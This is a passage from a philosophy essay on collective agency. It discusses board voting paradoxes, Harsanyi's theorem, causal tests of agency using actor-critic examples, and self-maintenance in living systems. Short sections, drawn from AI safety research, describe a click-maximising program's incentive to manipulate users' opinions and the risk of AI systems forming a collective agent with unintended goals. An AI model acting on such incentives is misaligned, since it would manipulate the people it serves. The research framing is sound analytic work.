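An individualist can accept all these facts about the vote and still deny that the hospital is an agent in addition to its trustees. Ludwig (2017) defends a view of this kind in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form* against Johannes Himmelreich. Himmelreich had described three judges who vote in the same pattern as the trustees, so that the panel finds the defendant guilty although no judge does. He concluded that the court's action is more than the judges' actions.

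Ludwig replies that "finds guilty" can mean either that a judge thinks the evidence shows guilt or that the court makes an official finding. An innocent person can be guilty in the official sense, and no judge could make an official finding alone. So the judges' opinions do not conflict with the court's verdict. The same distinction applies to the trustees, since Ames's opinion of the wing is different from a resolution of the board.

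Ludwig adds that the judges do intend the conviction. Each intends from the start that they will convict if every question gets a majority, and when every question gets one, each intends that they convict. He compares collective action to several people lifting a piano, which is one event to which each person contributes. If this is right, all three trustees have the goal of opening the wing once the votes are in, although each thinks that opening it is a mistake.

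Pettit thinks that when the vote settles what the group will do, no member yet intends the group to do it, and that the members' intentions are effects of the group's. Ludwig can answer that each member already had a conditional intention to follow the result. But the trustees would have had the same conditional intention if the vote had gone the other way, so it can't explain by itself why the hospital is opening the wing. A full explanation also needs the votes on the conditions and the rule for combining them. These are still facts about the trustees and what they agreed, which fits Ludwig's view. However, the wing opens without anyone having wanted it open beforehand, unlike the piano, which moves because people wanted to move it.

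Ludwig leaves open the possibility that a collection of people could be an agent. He discusses the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment in which the citizens of China pass signals to one another and to an artificial body, so that together they work like a single human mind. Ludwig says that if the right organisation is enough for a mind, the whole system is an individual agent, and it does not matter that its parts are agents too. His disagreement with Pettit is therefore about whether an organisation such as a board is enough like a mind. One vote about a wing is poor evidence that it is. The evidence would be better if the board had kept its resolutions consistent for decades while its members changed.

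Moen (2023) raises a different objection in *Groups as fictional agents*. He accepts that a group's judgements sometimes can't simply be the majority's, but he denies that the group controls them. Members can influence the outcome by deciding what goes on the agenda and by misreporting what they think. Suppose Ames foresees that all the conditions will pass. He can vote that the wing isn't needed, even though he thinks it is. Only Bell then supports that condition, so it fails and the wing stays shut. Whoever decides whether the board votes on the conditions or on the wing itself can also determine the outcome. Moen concludes that we can explain what groups do by what their members believe and want, and that group agency is at most a useful fiction.

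This is a serious objection to the trustees' example, because all three want to stop the wing and any one of them could do it with a single insincere vote. It is less serious if the trustees must publicly explain their votes, or if they vote on the conditions months apart, before anyone knows what will depend on the results. They may also care more about the integrity of the procedure than about the wing.

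Even if the trustees control the outcome, the hospital might still have goals, just as a person has goals although her brain cells control what she does. Moen could fairly reply that the comparison is weak. We can explain a person's actions by her brain cells without mentioning beliefs or wants, so we still have a use for an explanation that includes hers. Explaining the hospital's actions by its trustees already involves their beliefs and wants, and attributing beliefs and wants to the hospital would add a second set. But the trustees' beliefs about the wing are not enough to explain the decision, because with the same beliefs and a different voting rule, the hospital would do the opposite.

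### When voting yields no group goal

Sometimes the members all have clear goals and voting still produces no goal for the group. Suppose the trustees have opened the wing and must decide whether to use it as a maternity ward, an eye clinic or a stroke unit. They rank the options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | maternity | eyes | stroke |
| Bell | stroke | maternity | eyes |
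| Cole | eyes | stroke | maternity |

Ames and Bell prefer a maternity ward to an eye clinic, Ames and Cole prefer an eye clinic to a stroke unit, and Bell and Cole prefer a stroke unit to a maternity ward. The majority preference therefore forms a cycle, although each trustee's ranking is consistent. MathWorld's *Voting Paradoxes* gives the same pattern for three candidates in an election. The pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about it in 1785.

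The chair might put two of the options to a vote and then match the winner against the third. If the first vote is between maternity and eyes, maternity wins and then loses to stroke. If the first vote is between eyes and stroke, eyes wins and then loses to maternity. Whichever option the chair holds back will win. It would therefore be misleading to explain the hospital's new stroke unit or maternity ward by saying that the trustees' votes showed what the hospital wanted. An observer who attributed that preference to the hospital would make a wrong prediction if the trustees voted again in a different order.

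Brams and colleagues show that this is closely related to the paradox about combinations of votes. If each trustee is asked whether maternity is better than eyes, eyes better than stroke, and stroke better than maternity, Ames answers yes-yes-no, Bell yes-no-yes and Cole no-yes-yes. They gave the same answers about the three conditions, and again the winning combination is yes-yes-yes, which nobody chose. A sensible person could accept all three conditions for the wing, so the hospital can adopt that position and act on it. But preferring maternity to eyes, eyes to stroke and stroke to maternity gives no guidance on what to build.

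Such cycles can arise in real legislatures. In August 1846, the US House of Representatives considered whether to give President Polk two million dollars for negotiations with Mexico, and whether to attach the Wilmot Proviso, which would prohibit slavery in any land acquired from Mexico. Using the political scientist William Riker's reconstruction of the members' preferences, Brams and colleagues calculate that members preferred the money with the proviso to the money without it by 93 to 79, the money without the proviso to no action by about 130 to 42, and no action to the money with the proviso by 107 to 65. If the reconstruction is right, whether the House wanted an option depended on the alternative.

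Methods other than majority voting also have this problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule that always turns the members' rankings into a consistent group ranking must violate at least one of a few modest conditions, including that no member is a dictator. The trustees could escape the cycle by letting the chair choose, which would give the hospital a definite aim, but that aim would be the chair's.

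### Harsanyi's theorem and differing beliefs

Rankings leave out how much each person cares. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 takes this into account, and it connects the group's goals to the members' goals much more closely. Harsanyi assumed that each member chooses among risky prospects by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He assumed that the group does the same, and that it is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility W is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

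W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first member's utility, w₁ is its weight, and so on. The group is indifferent whenever all its members are, so its utility can depend only on theirs. An even chance of two outcomes also gives each member, and the group, the average of their utilities for the two outcomes, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

A group that follows Harsanyi's formula can still choose an option that is nobody's favourite. Suppose Ames assigns a utility of 10 to a new scanner, 7 to a bigger pharmacy and 0 to a car park, while Bell assigns 0, 7 and 10. With equal weights of 1, the pharmacy scores 14 and the others score 10 each, so the group should choose the pharmacy. But if all the weights are positive, the group can never prefer one option to another that every member likes more, because every term in the sum would be lower.

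The theorem assumes, however, that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the possible outcomes. When people disagree about the facts, as the trustees do, the formula can conflict with what everyone prefers. Suppose a donor offers to pay for a laboratory if interest rates rise and for a nursing school if they fall. Ames assigns a utility of 1 to the laboratory and 0 to the school, and Bell does the reverse. Ames is 80 per cent sure that rates will rise, and Bell is 80 per cent sure that they will fall, so each assigns the offer an expected utility of 0.8. The alternative is a library, which each values at 0.7, so both prefer the donor's offer.

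If each trustee has a weight of one half, the offer is worth 0.5 to the group whatever probability it assigns to a rise in rates, because exactly one trustee will get what he wants. The library is worth 0.7, so the formula favours it even though both trustees prefer the offer. If the group's probability lies between theirs, the formula can favour the offer only if one trustee has more than five sixths of the weight. As the value of the library approaches 0.8, the group can keep favouring the offer only by coming closer to adopting one trustee's probabilities and utilities outright.

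Perhaps the group should not follow a unanimous preference of this sort, since Ames and Bell agree about the offer only because each thinks the other is wrong about interest rates. The trustees likewise agree in rejecting the wing, but for incompatible reasons. Suppose that each condition was as likely as not to hold before anyone looked into it, that each trustee has an 80 per cent chance of being right about each condition, and that their errors are independent. The probability that a condition holds, given two votes for it and one against, is then

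(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8

The probability that all three conditions hold is 0.8³, or about 0.51. So an outsider who knew only how the trustees had voted would think it slightly more likely than not that the wing should open. The hospital's decision can therefore be reasonable even though every trustee disagrees with it.

### The hospital's priorities and the trustees' priorities

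The resolution to open the wing meets all three usual criteria for a goal much better than Dijkstra's ring does. The board's minutes record it, and the staff consult them. If the builder goes bankrupt, the hospital looks for another. Someone who has read the minutes will predict the hospital's next steps better than someone who has asked each trustee whether the wing should open.

But the wing is only one project, and the trustees presumably share the further aim of treating the sick. Their vote doesn't show that a group's highest priority could differ from the highest priority of every member. An example from Brams and colleagues does show this. Suppose the trustees rank four priorities:

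| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | teaching | safety | research | growth |
| Bell | research | safety | teaching | growth |
| Cole | growth | safety | teaching | research |

There is no cycle this time. Safety beats each of the other priorities by two votes to one, and the majority's full ranking is safety, teaching, research, growth. Every trustee ranks safety second, so none has the majority's ranking. The result would be the same if their shared second priority were the hospital's own survival instead of safety.

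That would not be enough to make survival the hospital's top goal. A ranking shows what the hospital would sacrifice for what, but not whether teaching and research serve survival or survival serves them. All three trustees would also want the hospital to survive, even though each wanted something else more. The hospital and its trustees differ more sharply in the vote on the wing, where the hospital sets out to do what each trustee had concluded it should not do.

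## Causal tests for the level at which a goal belongs

We cannot ask an ant or a simple program about its goals, as we can with people, but we can change what its actions lead to and see whether it then acts differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to propose a definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the system observes.

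Under the definition of Kenton and colleagues, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that exactly fits a pipe blocks the water as well as any device could, but it would not change its shape if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues think that the method of Orseau and colleagues could wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because the method uses only a system's actual behaviour. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition for AI systems under the name "functional agency".

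One can apply the definition to a whole system, or to one part of it while holding the other parts fixed. The two tests can give different answers, so the definition is useful for deciding whether a goal belongs to the whole system or to the part.

### The mouse on the ice

The simplest example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can set off to the left or to the right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse sets off to the right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it sets off to the left, the probability is 0.3, so a mouse that wants the cheese should go right.

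A causal model of one trial has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each, which specifies how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism variable for the choice is the mouse's policy, the one for the position is the chance of slipping, and the one for getting the cheese is the chance that the cheese is on the right.

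Suppose an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. Setting off to the right now succeeds with probability 0.3, and a mouse that has learned this will go left. If the experimenter instead keeps placing the cheese as before but makes the floor so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, the mouse will do best to set off to the left and slide to the right. In both cases, the mouse's policy responds to a change in what its actions lead to.

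The mouse must have a chance to discover the change. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese for a single trial and the mouse goes right as usual, this doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. The change has to last for many trials, and the experimenter has to record the mouse's policy after it has finished learning.

The mouse adapts to changes in the ice as well as in the cheese, but it presumably cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese. To check this, the experimenter can hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position was only a means of getting cheese.

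In principle, a similar experiment could show whether survival is the hospital's top goal. If a neighbouring hospital were ready to treat every patient equally well, the patients' care would no longer depend on the first hospital staying open. A hospital that wanted to survive only for its patients' sake would then stop adapting to threats of closure. Nobody is likely to run this experiment, but Kenton and colleagues intend their method for thought experiments as well as real ones.

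### Thermostats and their designers

A thermostat fails the test because it would keep chilling a cold room if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, but the thermostat by itself is not.

They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain a numerical reward. Once training ends, the program's policy no longer changes, so it won't adapt if its actions begin to have different effects. The training process passes the test because it would have produced a different policy in the changed environment. In their view, simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them.

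Ashby's homeostat passes the test by itself whenever its switches can compensate for the change, as they did when Ashby reversed one of its connections. A hospital whose offices follow fixed routines is more like the thermostat. If its trustees rewrite any routines that stop working, the system that passes the test has to include the trustees.

### An actor and a critic

In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a common design, one component chooses actions and another predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues analyse a version with a single choice. The actor's action leads to a state of the world, which determines the reward. The actor's score is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's score is −(reward − prediction)², so its highest possible score is 0.

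Suppose the actor can pull a left lever, which brings a reward of 1, or a right lever, which brings 3. The critic predicts both rewards correctly and the actor pulls the right lever. An experimenter then swaps the rewards. The table shows what happens if the experimenter also stops one component from adapting, assuming that the critic, when it can adapt, learns both new rewards.

| | Critic's predictions (left, right) | Actor's choice | Reward |
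|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 1, 3 | right | 3 |
| After the swap, critic held fixed | 1, 3 | right | 1 |
| After the swap, actor held fixed | 3, 1 | right | 1 |
| After the swap, both free to adapt | 3, 1 | left | 3 |

The actor keeps pulling the right lever when the critic is held fixed, even though the left lever now gives more reward. It would switch at once if the experimenter changed the critic's predictions instead of the rewards, so the actor pursues predicted reward.

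The critic does respond to the swap, but it pursues accurate predictions, so it doesn't pursue reward either. While the actor is stuck with the right lever, the critic scores −(1 − 3)² = −4 for its old prediction of 3 and 0 for the correct prediction of 1. It would also score 0 for correctly predicting a reward of 3, so a larger reward doesn't improve its score.

When both the actor and the critic can adapt, the critic learns the new rewards and the actor moves to the left lever, which brings the reward back to 3. Because the pair changes its behaviour in a way that restores the reward, the system as a whole pursues reward, although neither component does.

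This depends on the critic being right about both levers, which its score alone does not ensure. Suppose that after the swap the critic predicts 0 for the left lever, which actually gives 3, and 1 for the right lever, which does give 1. The actor pulls the right lever because it has the higher prediction, and the critic gets a perfect score. Neither can do better by changing alone, so the pair could miss the reward of 3 indefinitely. The pair reliably pursues reward only if something also corrects the critic's predictions about the lever the actor isn't pulling, for example if the actor occasionally tries each lever.

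A hospital could have the same structure. Its planning office might earn bonuses for accurately forecasting how likely the hospital is to stay open under each possible budget, and its director might have instructions to adopt the budget with the highest forecast chance. The planners could then care only about forecasting accurately, and the director only about following instructions, while the hospital as a whole changed its budget in whatever way would keep it open.

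### The puzzle about incentives

The actor-critic case also posed a problem for a method for predicting what an AI system will try to influence. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) represent an agent's situation as a diagram whose arrows stand for causal influence. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if it can affect its own utility through that variable. This is possible only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. For example, a program that chooses posts to maximize clicks may affect a user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks. The program could therefore have an incentive to manipulate those opinions, even if its designers don't want it to.

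In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned this method in a private communication that Kenton and colleagues report. It seems reasonable to draw the actor-critic system with the critic as its only agent. The path from the critic's prediction to its accuracy score then bypasses the state and the reward, so the diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence either. But the system is clearly trying to influence both.

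Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram is wrong. Experiments like those with the levers reveal two agents, and the method of Everitt and colleagues covers only diagrams with a single decision. They add that a coarser diagram is also accurate. It leaves out the critic and shows one agent whose action leads to a state and then to a reward. In that diagram, the state and the reward lie on the path from the decision to the utility, so the expected incentives appear. But they do not explain what justifies replacing two agents with one.

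They also found a similar practical case. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding the program for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks, to remove the incentive to manipulate opinions. This could fail if developers build the model from data on how people have reacted to earlier posts. If posts began to change people's opinions in a different way, the predictions would change, and so would the program's choice of posts. The program pursues only predicted clicks, just as the actor pursues only predicted reward, but the larger system that includes the process updating the predictions adapts to how the posts change people.

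### When one agent can stand for several

A causal abstraction is a simpler model that predicts the same effects of interventions as a more detailed model of the same system. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of 99 voters and a campaign that can broadcast two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for every voter. The simpler model divides the voters into three groups of 33, so that each advertisement has the same chance of persuading everyone within a group, and records only each group's total and which side wins.

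One can work out what an advertisement would do by broadcasting it in the detailed model and adding up the votes in each group, or by broadcasting it in the simpler model and reading off the totals. If both methods always give the same probabilities, the simpler model is faithful to the detailed one, but only for a chosen set of interventions. Changing voter 3's mind, for instance, has no clear counterpart in a model that contains only groups. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), which uses a version of the same example, treats this way of combining separate clusters of variables as perhaps the paradigm of causal abstraction.

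Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, use causal abstraction to say when several agents amount to one. They are concerned that simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has. Their detailed model contains the separate agents, and the simpler model has a single agent in their place. In simplified notation, the simpler model is an abstraction if

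P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

Here y is a change to some of the mechanisms in the detailed model, and V stands for the values of its variables after the separate agents have adapted to that change. The function τ translates these values into the terms of the simpler model. On the right, ω(y) is the corresponding change to the simpler model, and V* the values of its variables after the single agent has adapted. The equation must hold for every change that ω translates, and also when there is no change.

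The single agent must also respond rationally to some utility function in every situation. A constant utility function would satisfy this requirement trivially, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent "non-trivial" only if it follows different policies in at least two situations.

They prove that the actor-critic pair qualifies as a single agent. In their version there are two actions, 0 and 1, and two states, also 0 and 1, and each state either brings a reward or doesn't. Let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in the two states, and let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities that action 0 and action 1 lead to state 1. The probability of a reward is then

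- s₀r₁ + (1 − s₀)r₀ for action 0
- s₁r₁ + (1 − s₁)r₀ for action 1

The critic predicts these two numbers, and the actor takes the action with the higher prediction. A single agent that wanted the reward would compare the same numbers and take the same action. The pair and the single agent therefore reach the same states and rewards with the same probabilities, whatever values an experimenter gives to r₀, r₁, s₀ and s₁. This equivalence justifies the coarser diagram and solves Christiano's puzzle.

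The proof assumes that the critic predicts correctly for both actions, so it leaves out cases where the pair gets stuck. It also covers only changes to the action, the state and the reward. The critic has no counterpart in the simpler model, so ω does not translate changes to the critic. If someone freezes the critic's predictions and swaps the rewards, the single-agent model will wrongly predict that the pair changes levers. "The pair pursues reward" is therefore true provided that the critic is working. That condition is hardly a reason to reject the claim, because what we say about a person's goals also assumes that her brain is working.

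Components can share a goal without forming a collective agent, as an example from Jørgensen and colleagues shows. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and always receive the same payoff, which is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 twice. But two separate agents may both keep choosing 0, because either would receive nothing if it switched alone. The detailed model with two agents therefore has two possible outcomes, while the simpler model with one agent has only one, so the pair does not count as a single agent. It would count as one if each agent assumed that the other would respond in the best way, since both would then choose 1.

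Kenton and colleagues' procedure does not make this distinction. They acknowledge that when a person and a robot assistant have the same utility function, it wrongly classifies all their decisions as belonging to one agent.

### Components that respond to nothing

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some systems cannot be agents at a higher level. They say a component has an independent mechanism if its policy stays the same whatever happens to the mechanisms of the rest of the system. When a simpler model merges several such components into one unit, that unit is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold. Every change one can make in the simpler model must correspond to some change in the detailed model, and τ must give different inputs to the unit different descriptions.

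None of the components ever changes its policy, so together they always respond to a given input in the same way. Since τ keeps the inputs distinct, the same is true of the merged unit, so it follows the same policy in every situation.

Each machine in Dijkstra's ring has an independent mechanism, because it follows its rule whatever the other machines do. If the simpler model's inputs are the four machines' numbers and the daemon's choice of which machine moves, then no two inputs have the same description and the theorem applies. The ring is not a non-trivial agent, even though it recovers from every fault in its numbers.

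The theorem does not apply if the simpler model records only how many machines may move. Three machines may move when the ring is at (0,2,1,3), and also when it is at (0,1,0,1). If machine 3 moves next, (0,2,1,3) becomes (0,2,1,1), where two machines may move, but (0,1,0,1) becomes (0,1,0,0), where three still may. An observer who saw only the count would see the ring respond differently to what looks like the same input. If one kind of fault then became more common, the count would make it look as if the ring had changed its policy when it had not. Beckers and Halpern warn against combining variables in a way that lumps together states with different effects, as the count does.

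A direct change to the ring leads to the same conclusion. When the machines have only two numbers to use and the ring fails to recover, none of them adopts a better rule. Dijkstra would have written different rules for such machines, so the ring passes Kenton and colleagues' test only if we include its designer.

The theorem also applies to the hospital. If nothing could lead its three offices to change their routines, the hospital will not count as a non-trivial agent in a sufficiently detailed model, however many floods and bad years it has survived. For it to count as one, at least one office would have to change its policy when circumstances changed. The office wouldn't have to do this for the sake of survival, just as the critic doesn't revise its predictions for the sake of reward.

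### Five countries as five agents

Few groups will match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tried to measure how close a group comes. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens altogether, of whom 99 live in the smallest country and 412 in the largest. Each country votes on how much pollution to emit. If q is a country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five, a citizen's utility is

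aq − bq² − dQ²

Each citizen benefits from her own country's pollution, though less and less as it increases, and suffers from the world's pollution. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The researchers lowered a for many citizens at once, as a tax or a campaign might do, and calculated where the five countries' pollution would settle.

In the simpler model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². Such a country does best by choosing

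q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

So only two ratios matter. A/B reflects how much the country wants to pollute, and D/B reflects how far it cuts back when total pollution rises. For two of the three voting rules, the researchers estimated D/B by changing the preferences of people in the other countries and seeing how the country responded. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict every country's A/B from the changes to the citizens' preferences, and tested it on 500 new interventions.

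They compared three voting rules:

- Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their utility functions and the country chooses the level of pollution with the highest total utility. Payments make it in each citizen's interest to report honestly.
- Under median voting, the country adopts the median of the levels that its citizens prefer.
- Under a random dictator, the country draws one citizen by lot and follows her utility function.

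The baseline always predicts that pollution will be the same as it was before any intervention. For the random dictator, that level is the average over many draws. The table gives the average size of the errors, added up over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
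| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The result for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule is mainly a check on the method. The citizens' utility functions sum to exactly the form Aq − Bq² − DQ², so each country is the kind of agent the simpler model describes. The remaining error comes from estimation. The country's goal in this case is Harsanyi's weighted sum with equal weights.

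The random dictator is unpredictable for a different reason. Each dictator has a definite goal, but the next draw may pick someone with quite different preferences. The baseline's error is nearly four times as large here as under the other rules, so any method that lacks information about who won the draw will do badly. Jørgensen and colleagues take the result to show that ω is hard to learn for this rule.

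The test is easier to pass than it seems, even for median voting, which looks like the most interesting case because nothing guarantees that a country following it will behave as if it had a utility function of this form. Once D/B is fixed for every country, the right five values of A/B can produce any five levels of pollution. The network sets these values separately for each intervention, and it can use information about the citizens of all five countries. It could therefore learn to match any voting rule whose results depend on the interventions in a regular way, even if the countries behaved nothing like agents.

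Beckers and Halpern warned that a separately chosen translation of interventions can hide essential differences between two models. Jørgensen and colleagues put few restrictions on this translation, ω, because they think the right ones depend on the context. Here, a stricter test would let a country's A/B depend only on its own citizens, then check whether it responds to changes abroad as the formula requires. It would also help to compare the errors with those of an equally flexible model of pollution that doesn't treat countries as agents. The simulation is meant as a proof of concept, and Jørgensen and colleagues say they chose simplicity over realistic assumptions.

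### Variables, rationality and what lies inside

Causal tests can also give different answers depending on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its readings. When the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If she leaves out the readings instead, the goal is to produce a certain kind of thermometer.

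These descriptions are compatible, but the example shows how easy it is to mistake a means for a goal. When a model omits what an agent ultimately cares about, whatever leads to it will look like the goal. If an analyst's model of the hospital includes budgets, staff and closure but not patients, the analyst may well find that the hospital aims at survival, because the model contains nothing that survival could be a means to.

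Whether a system follows a rule or changes it also depends on the model. The critic's learning method never changes, so over its whole history the critic follows one fixed rule that maps past rewards to present predictions. It changes its policy only if we count each lever pull as a separate trial. We therefore have to decide what counts as a trial before comparing the critic with Dijkstra's ring.

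Both approaches make assumptions about rationality too. Kenton and colleagues can guarantee correct results only if every agent makes the best available choice in every situation. Under their test, a finance office that took a year to notice a new law would seem not to care about it. Jørgensen and colleagues allow other standards of rationality, but then the choice of standard can decide whether a group is an agent, as it does for the two agents with the same payoff. Their models also describe only the points at which agents settle, so they leave out programs that keep adjusting to one another and never settle.

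These are tests of behaviour, and Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that rational, goal-driven behaviour is all there is to agency. Someone who thinks a goal must be encoded will ask where the actor-critic pair encodes its goal of getting reward. The critic's predictions represent how much reward each lever brings, but only the actor favours larger numbers, and nothing in the actor makes those numbers stand for reward. One can argue that the two components encode the goal together although neither encodes it alone, as with the three dials that jointly set a room's temperature.

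## Self-maintenance as the top goal of an autonomous system

The actor and critic programs would still exist if they stopped getting reward, but a bacterium that stopped getting food would soon fall apart, because its proteins and membrane wear out and only its own activity replaces them. Some biologists and philosophers think this gives living things a special kind of goal, to keep themselves going. If they are right, self-maintenance could be an organism's top goal even though no molecule or organ in it has that goal.

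### How a living system maintains itself

Maturana and Varela described living systems as autopoietic, from the Greek for "self" and "production". *Biological Organization*, a book on the tradition they helped to found, explains autopoiesis as a network of processes that produce the components that keep the network running. A cell mainly produces itself, unlike a car factory, which produces cars.

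This description is too loose to pick out living things. The water cycle also consists of things that produce one another, since water evaporates from a lake, forms clouds, falls as rain and flows back to the lake in a river. *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) makes the idea more exact by distinguishing processes from the constraints that act on them. Blood vessels, for example, direct oxygen that would otherwise only diffuse. Like the hospital's roof, they change much more slowly than the process they constrain.

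One constraint depends on another if the other acts on a process that produces or repairs it. A set of constraints is closed if it meets three conditions:

- Each constraint in the set depends directly on another one in the set.
- Each constraint in the set helps to produce or repair another one in the set.
- The set does not divide into two separate closed sets.

A hypothetical cell, far simpler than any real one, has a membrane, a ribosome that assembles proteins, and an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction).

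| Constraint | What it does | What it helps to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Holds the cell's raw materials together | New ribosomes |
| Ribosome | Assembles small molecules into proteins | New enzymes |
| Enzyme | Speeds up the reaction that makes fats | New membrane |

If the cell lives in a hollow in a rock, the hollow keeps water around the cell, but the cell does nothing to maintain the rock. The rock is therefore a constraint outside the closed set. An empty shell that the cell sheds is also a constraint outside the set if it diverts the water without helping the cell.

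The water cycle isn't closed in this sense. Rain turns into a river but does not act as a constraint on the river's production. That constraint is the slope of the ground, which the cycle doesn't make. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, admit that rivers carve their own beds, but point out that the water cycle would exist even if they didn't.

Closure also takes time. Let m, r and e be the time scales on which the membrane, the ribosome and the enzyme act. New ribosomes then form on the time scale m, new enzymes on r, and new membrane on e. The difference between the time scale on which a constraint acts and the one on which it forms is r − m for the ribosome, e − r for the enzyme and m − e for the membrane. These differences add up to zero, so unless all three time scales are equal, at least one constraint must act more slowly than it forms, and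 at least one must act faster. Alkaline phosphatase, for instance, is an enzyme that forms quickly but acts on the slow hardening of bone. A snapshot of an organism therefore can't show that it is closed. For an adult mammal, Montévil and Mossio think one must consider processes that take from a fraction of a second to a large part of its life.

*Biological Organization* reports that Cusimano and Sterner doubt there is a single correct way to identify a system's constraints, and think that whether the system counts as closed depends on what one wants to explain. But however one describes the bacterium, its parts need one another to keep from wearing out, which is not true of the parts of a clock.

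### From functions to purposes

The philosophers Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard used this mutual dependence to explain what it is for a part to have a function. On their account, as Barandiaran and Rama describe it, a part's function is whatever the rest of the system presupposes it will do. The liver, the lungs and the veins can keep going only if the heart pumps blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function. No other organ relies on the heart's thumping noise, so making that noise is not its function. The needs of the other organs also determine how fast the heart should pump, so a heart that pumps too slowly for them is malfunctioning.

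Maturana and Varela held, according to Mossio and Bich, that autopoietic systems have no goals and that talk of purposes is at most a useful aid to research. They objected to biologists who attributed an organism's self-maintenance to its genes alone, and to those who explained its purposes by its evolutionary history, which they thought irrelevant to how an individual organism works.

Varela later changed his mind, and in a 2002 paper he and Andreas Weber argued that autopoietic systems do have purposes of their own. They drew on Kant's idea that an organism is a "natural purpose", whose parts produce one another and the whole. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production was not enough for this, because a system might go on producing itself until the moment it disintegrated without detecting that its situation was getting worse. He therefore added the requirement of adaptivity,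 the ability to detect and counteract a drift towards the limits of what the system can survive.

Mossio and Bich base purposes on closure, which means that an organism's activity helps to bring about the conditions on which its own existence depends. They identify the organism's goal with those conditions. A knife's purpose is to cut things, not to maintain the knife, and it comes from whoever made or uses it. They argue that an organism has its own standard of success, because it must behave in certain ways or cease to exist.

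This would answer the objection to saying that Dijkstra's ring has a goal, that only Dijkstra's choice made some of its states correct and others faulty. If the good states for a bacterium are those in which it can continue to exist, no one has to choose them.

### The argument for a top goal

These ideas suggest an argument that self-maintenance is the top goal of an autonomous system:

1. The function of each part is its contribution to keeping the whole going.
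2. Whatever the functions of the parts jointly contribute to is a goal of the system.
3. The system's other goals serve this goal.
4. Keeping the whole going serves no further goal of the system.
5. No part has the goal of keeping the whole going.
6. So keeping the whole going is the system's top goal, and it belongs to the whole and to none of its parts.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends heavily on the second. A part can have a function without having a goal, so it isn't obvious that many functions together amount to a goal. The third premise is easy to overlook, because a system could maintain itself for no further purpose and still have other goals unrelated to survival.

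### Whether natural selection fixes functions

Most philosophers who explain functions scientifically appeal to natural selection rather than to what a part now does for the organism. On their view, a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured parts of that kind, called a selected-effect function. Hearts, for example, are for pumping blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce.

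The two accounts usually agree. But suppose a mutation gives one fish a protein that stops ice from forming in its blood, and the fish survives a winter that kills the rest. The protein has a function on the organisational account as soon as the fish's other parts depend on it, but on the selected-effect account it has none until selection has favoured it in later generations. Milk glands are the opposite case, since they do nothing to maintain the mother but were favoured by selection because they feed her young.

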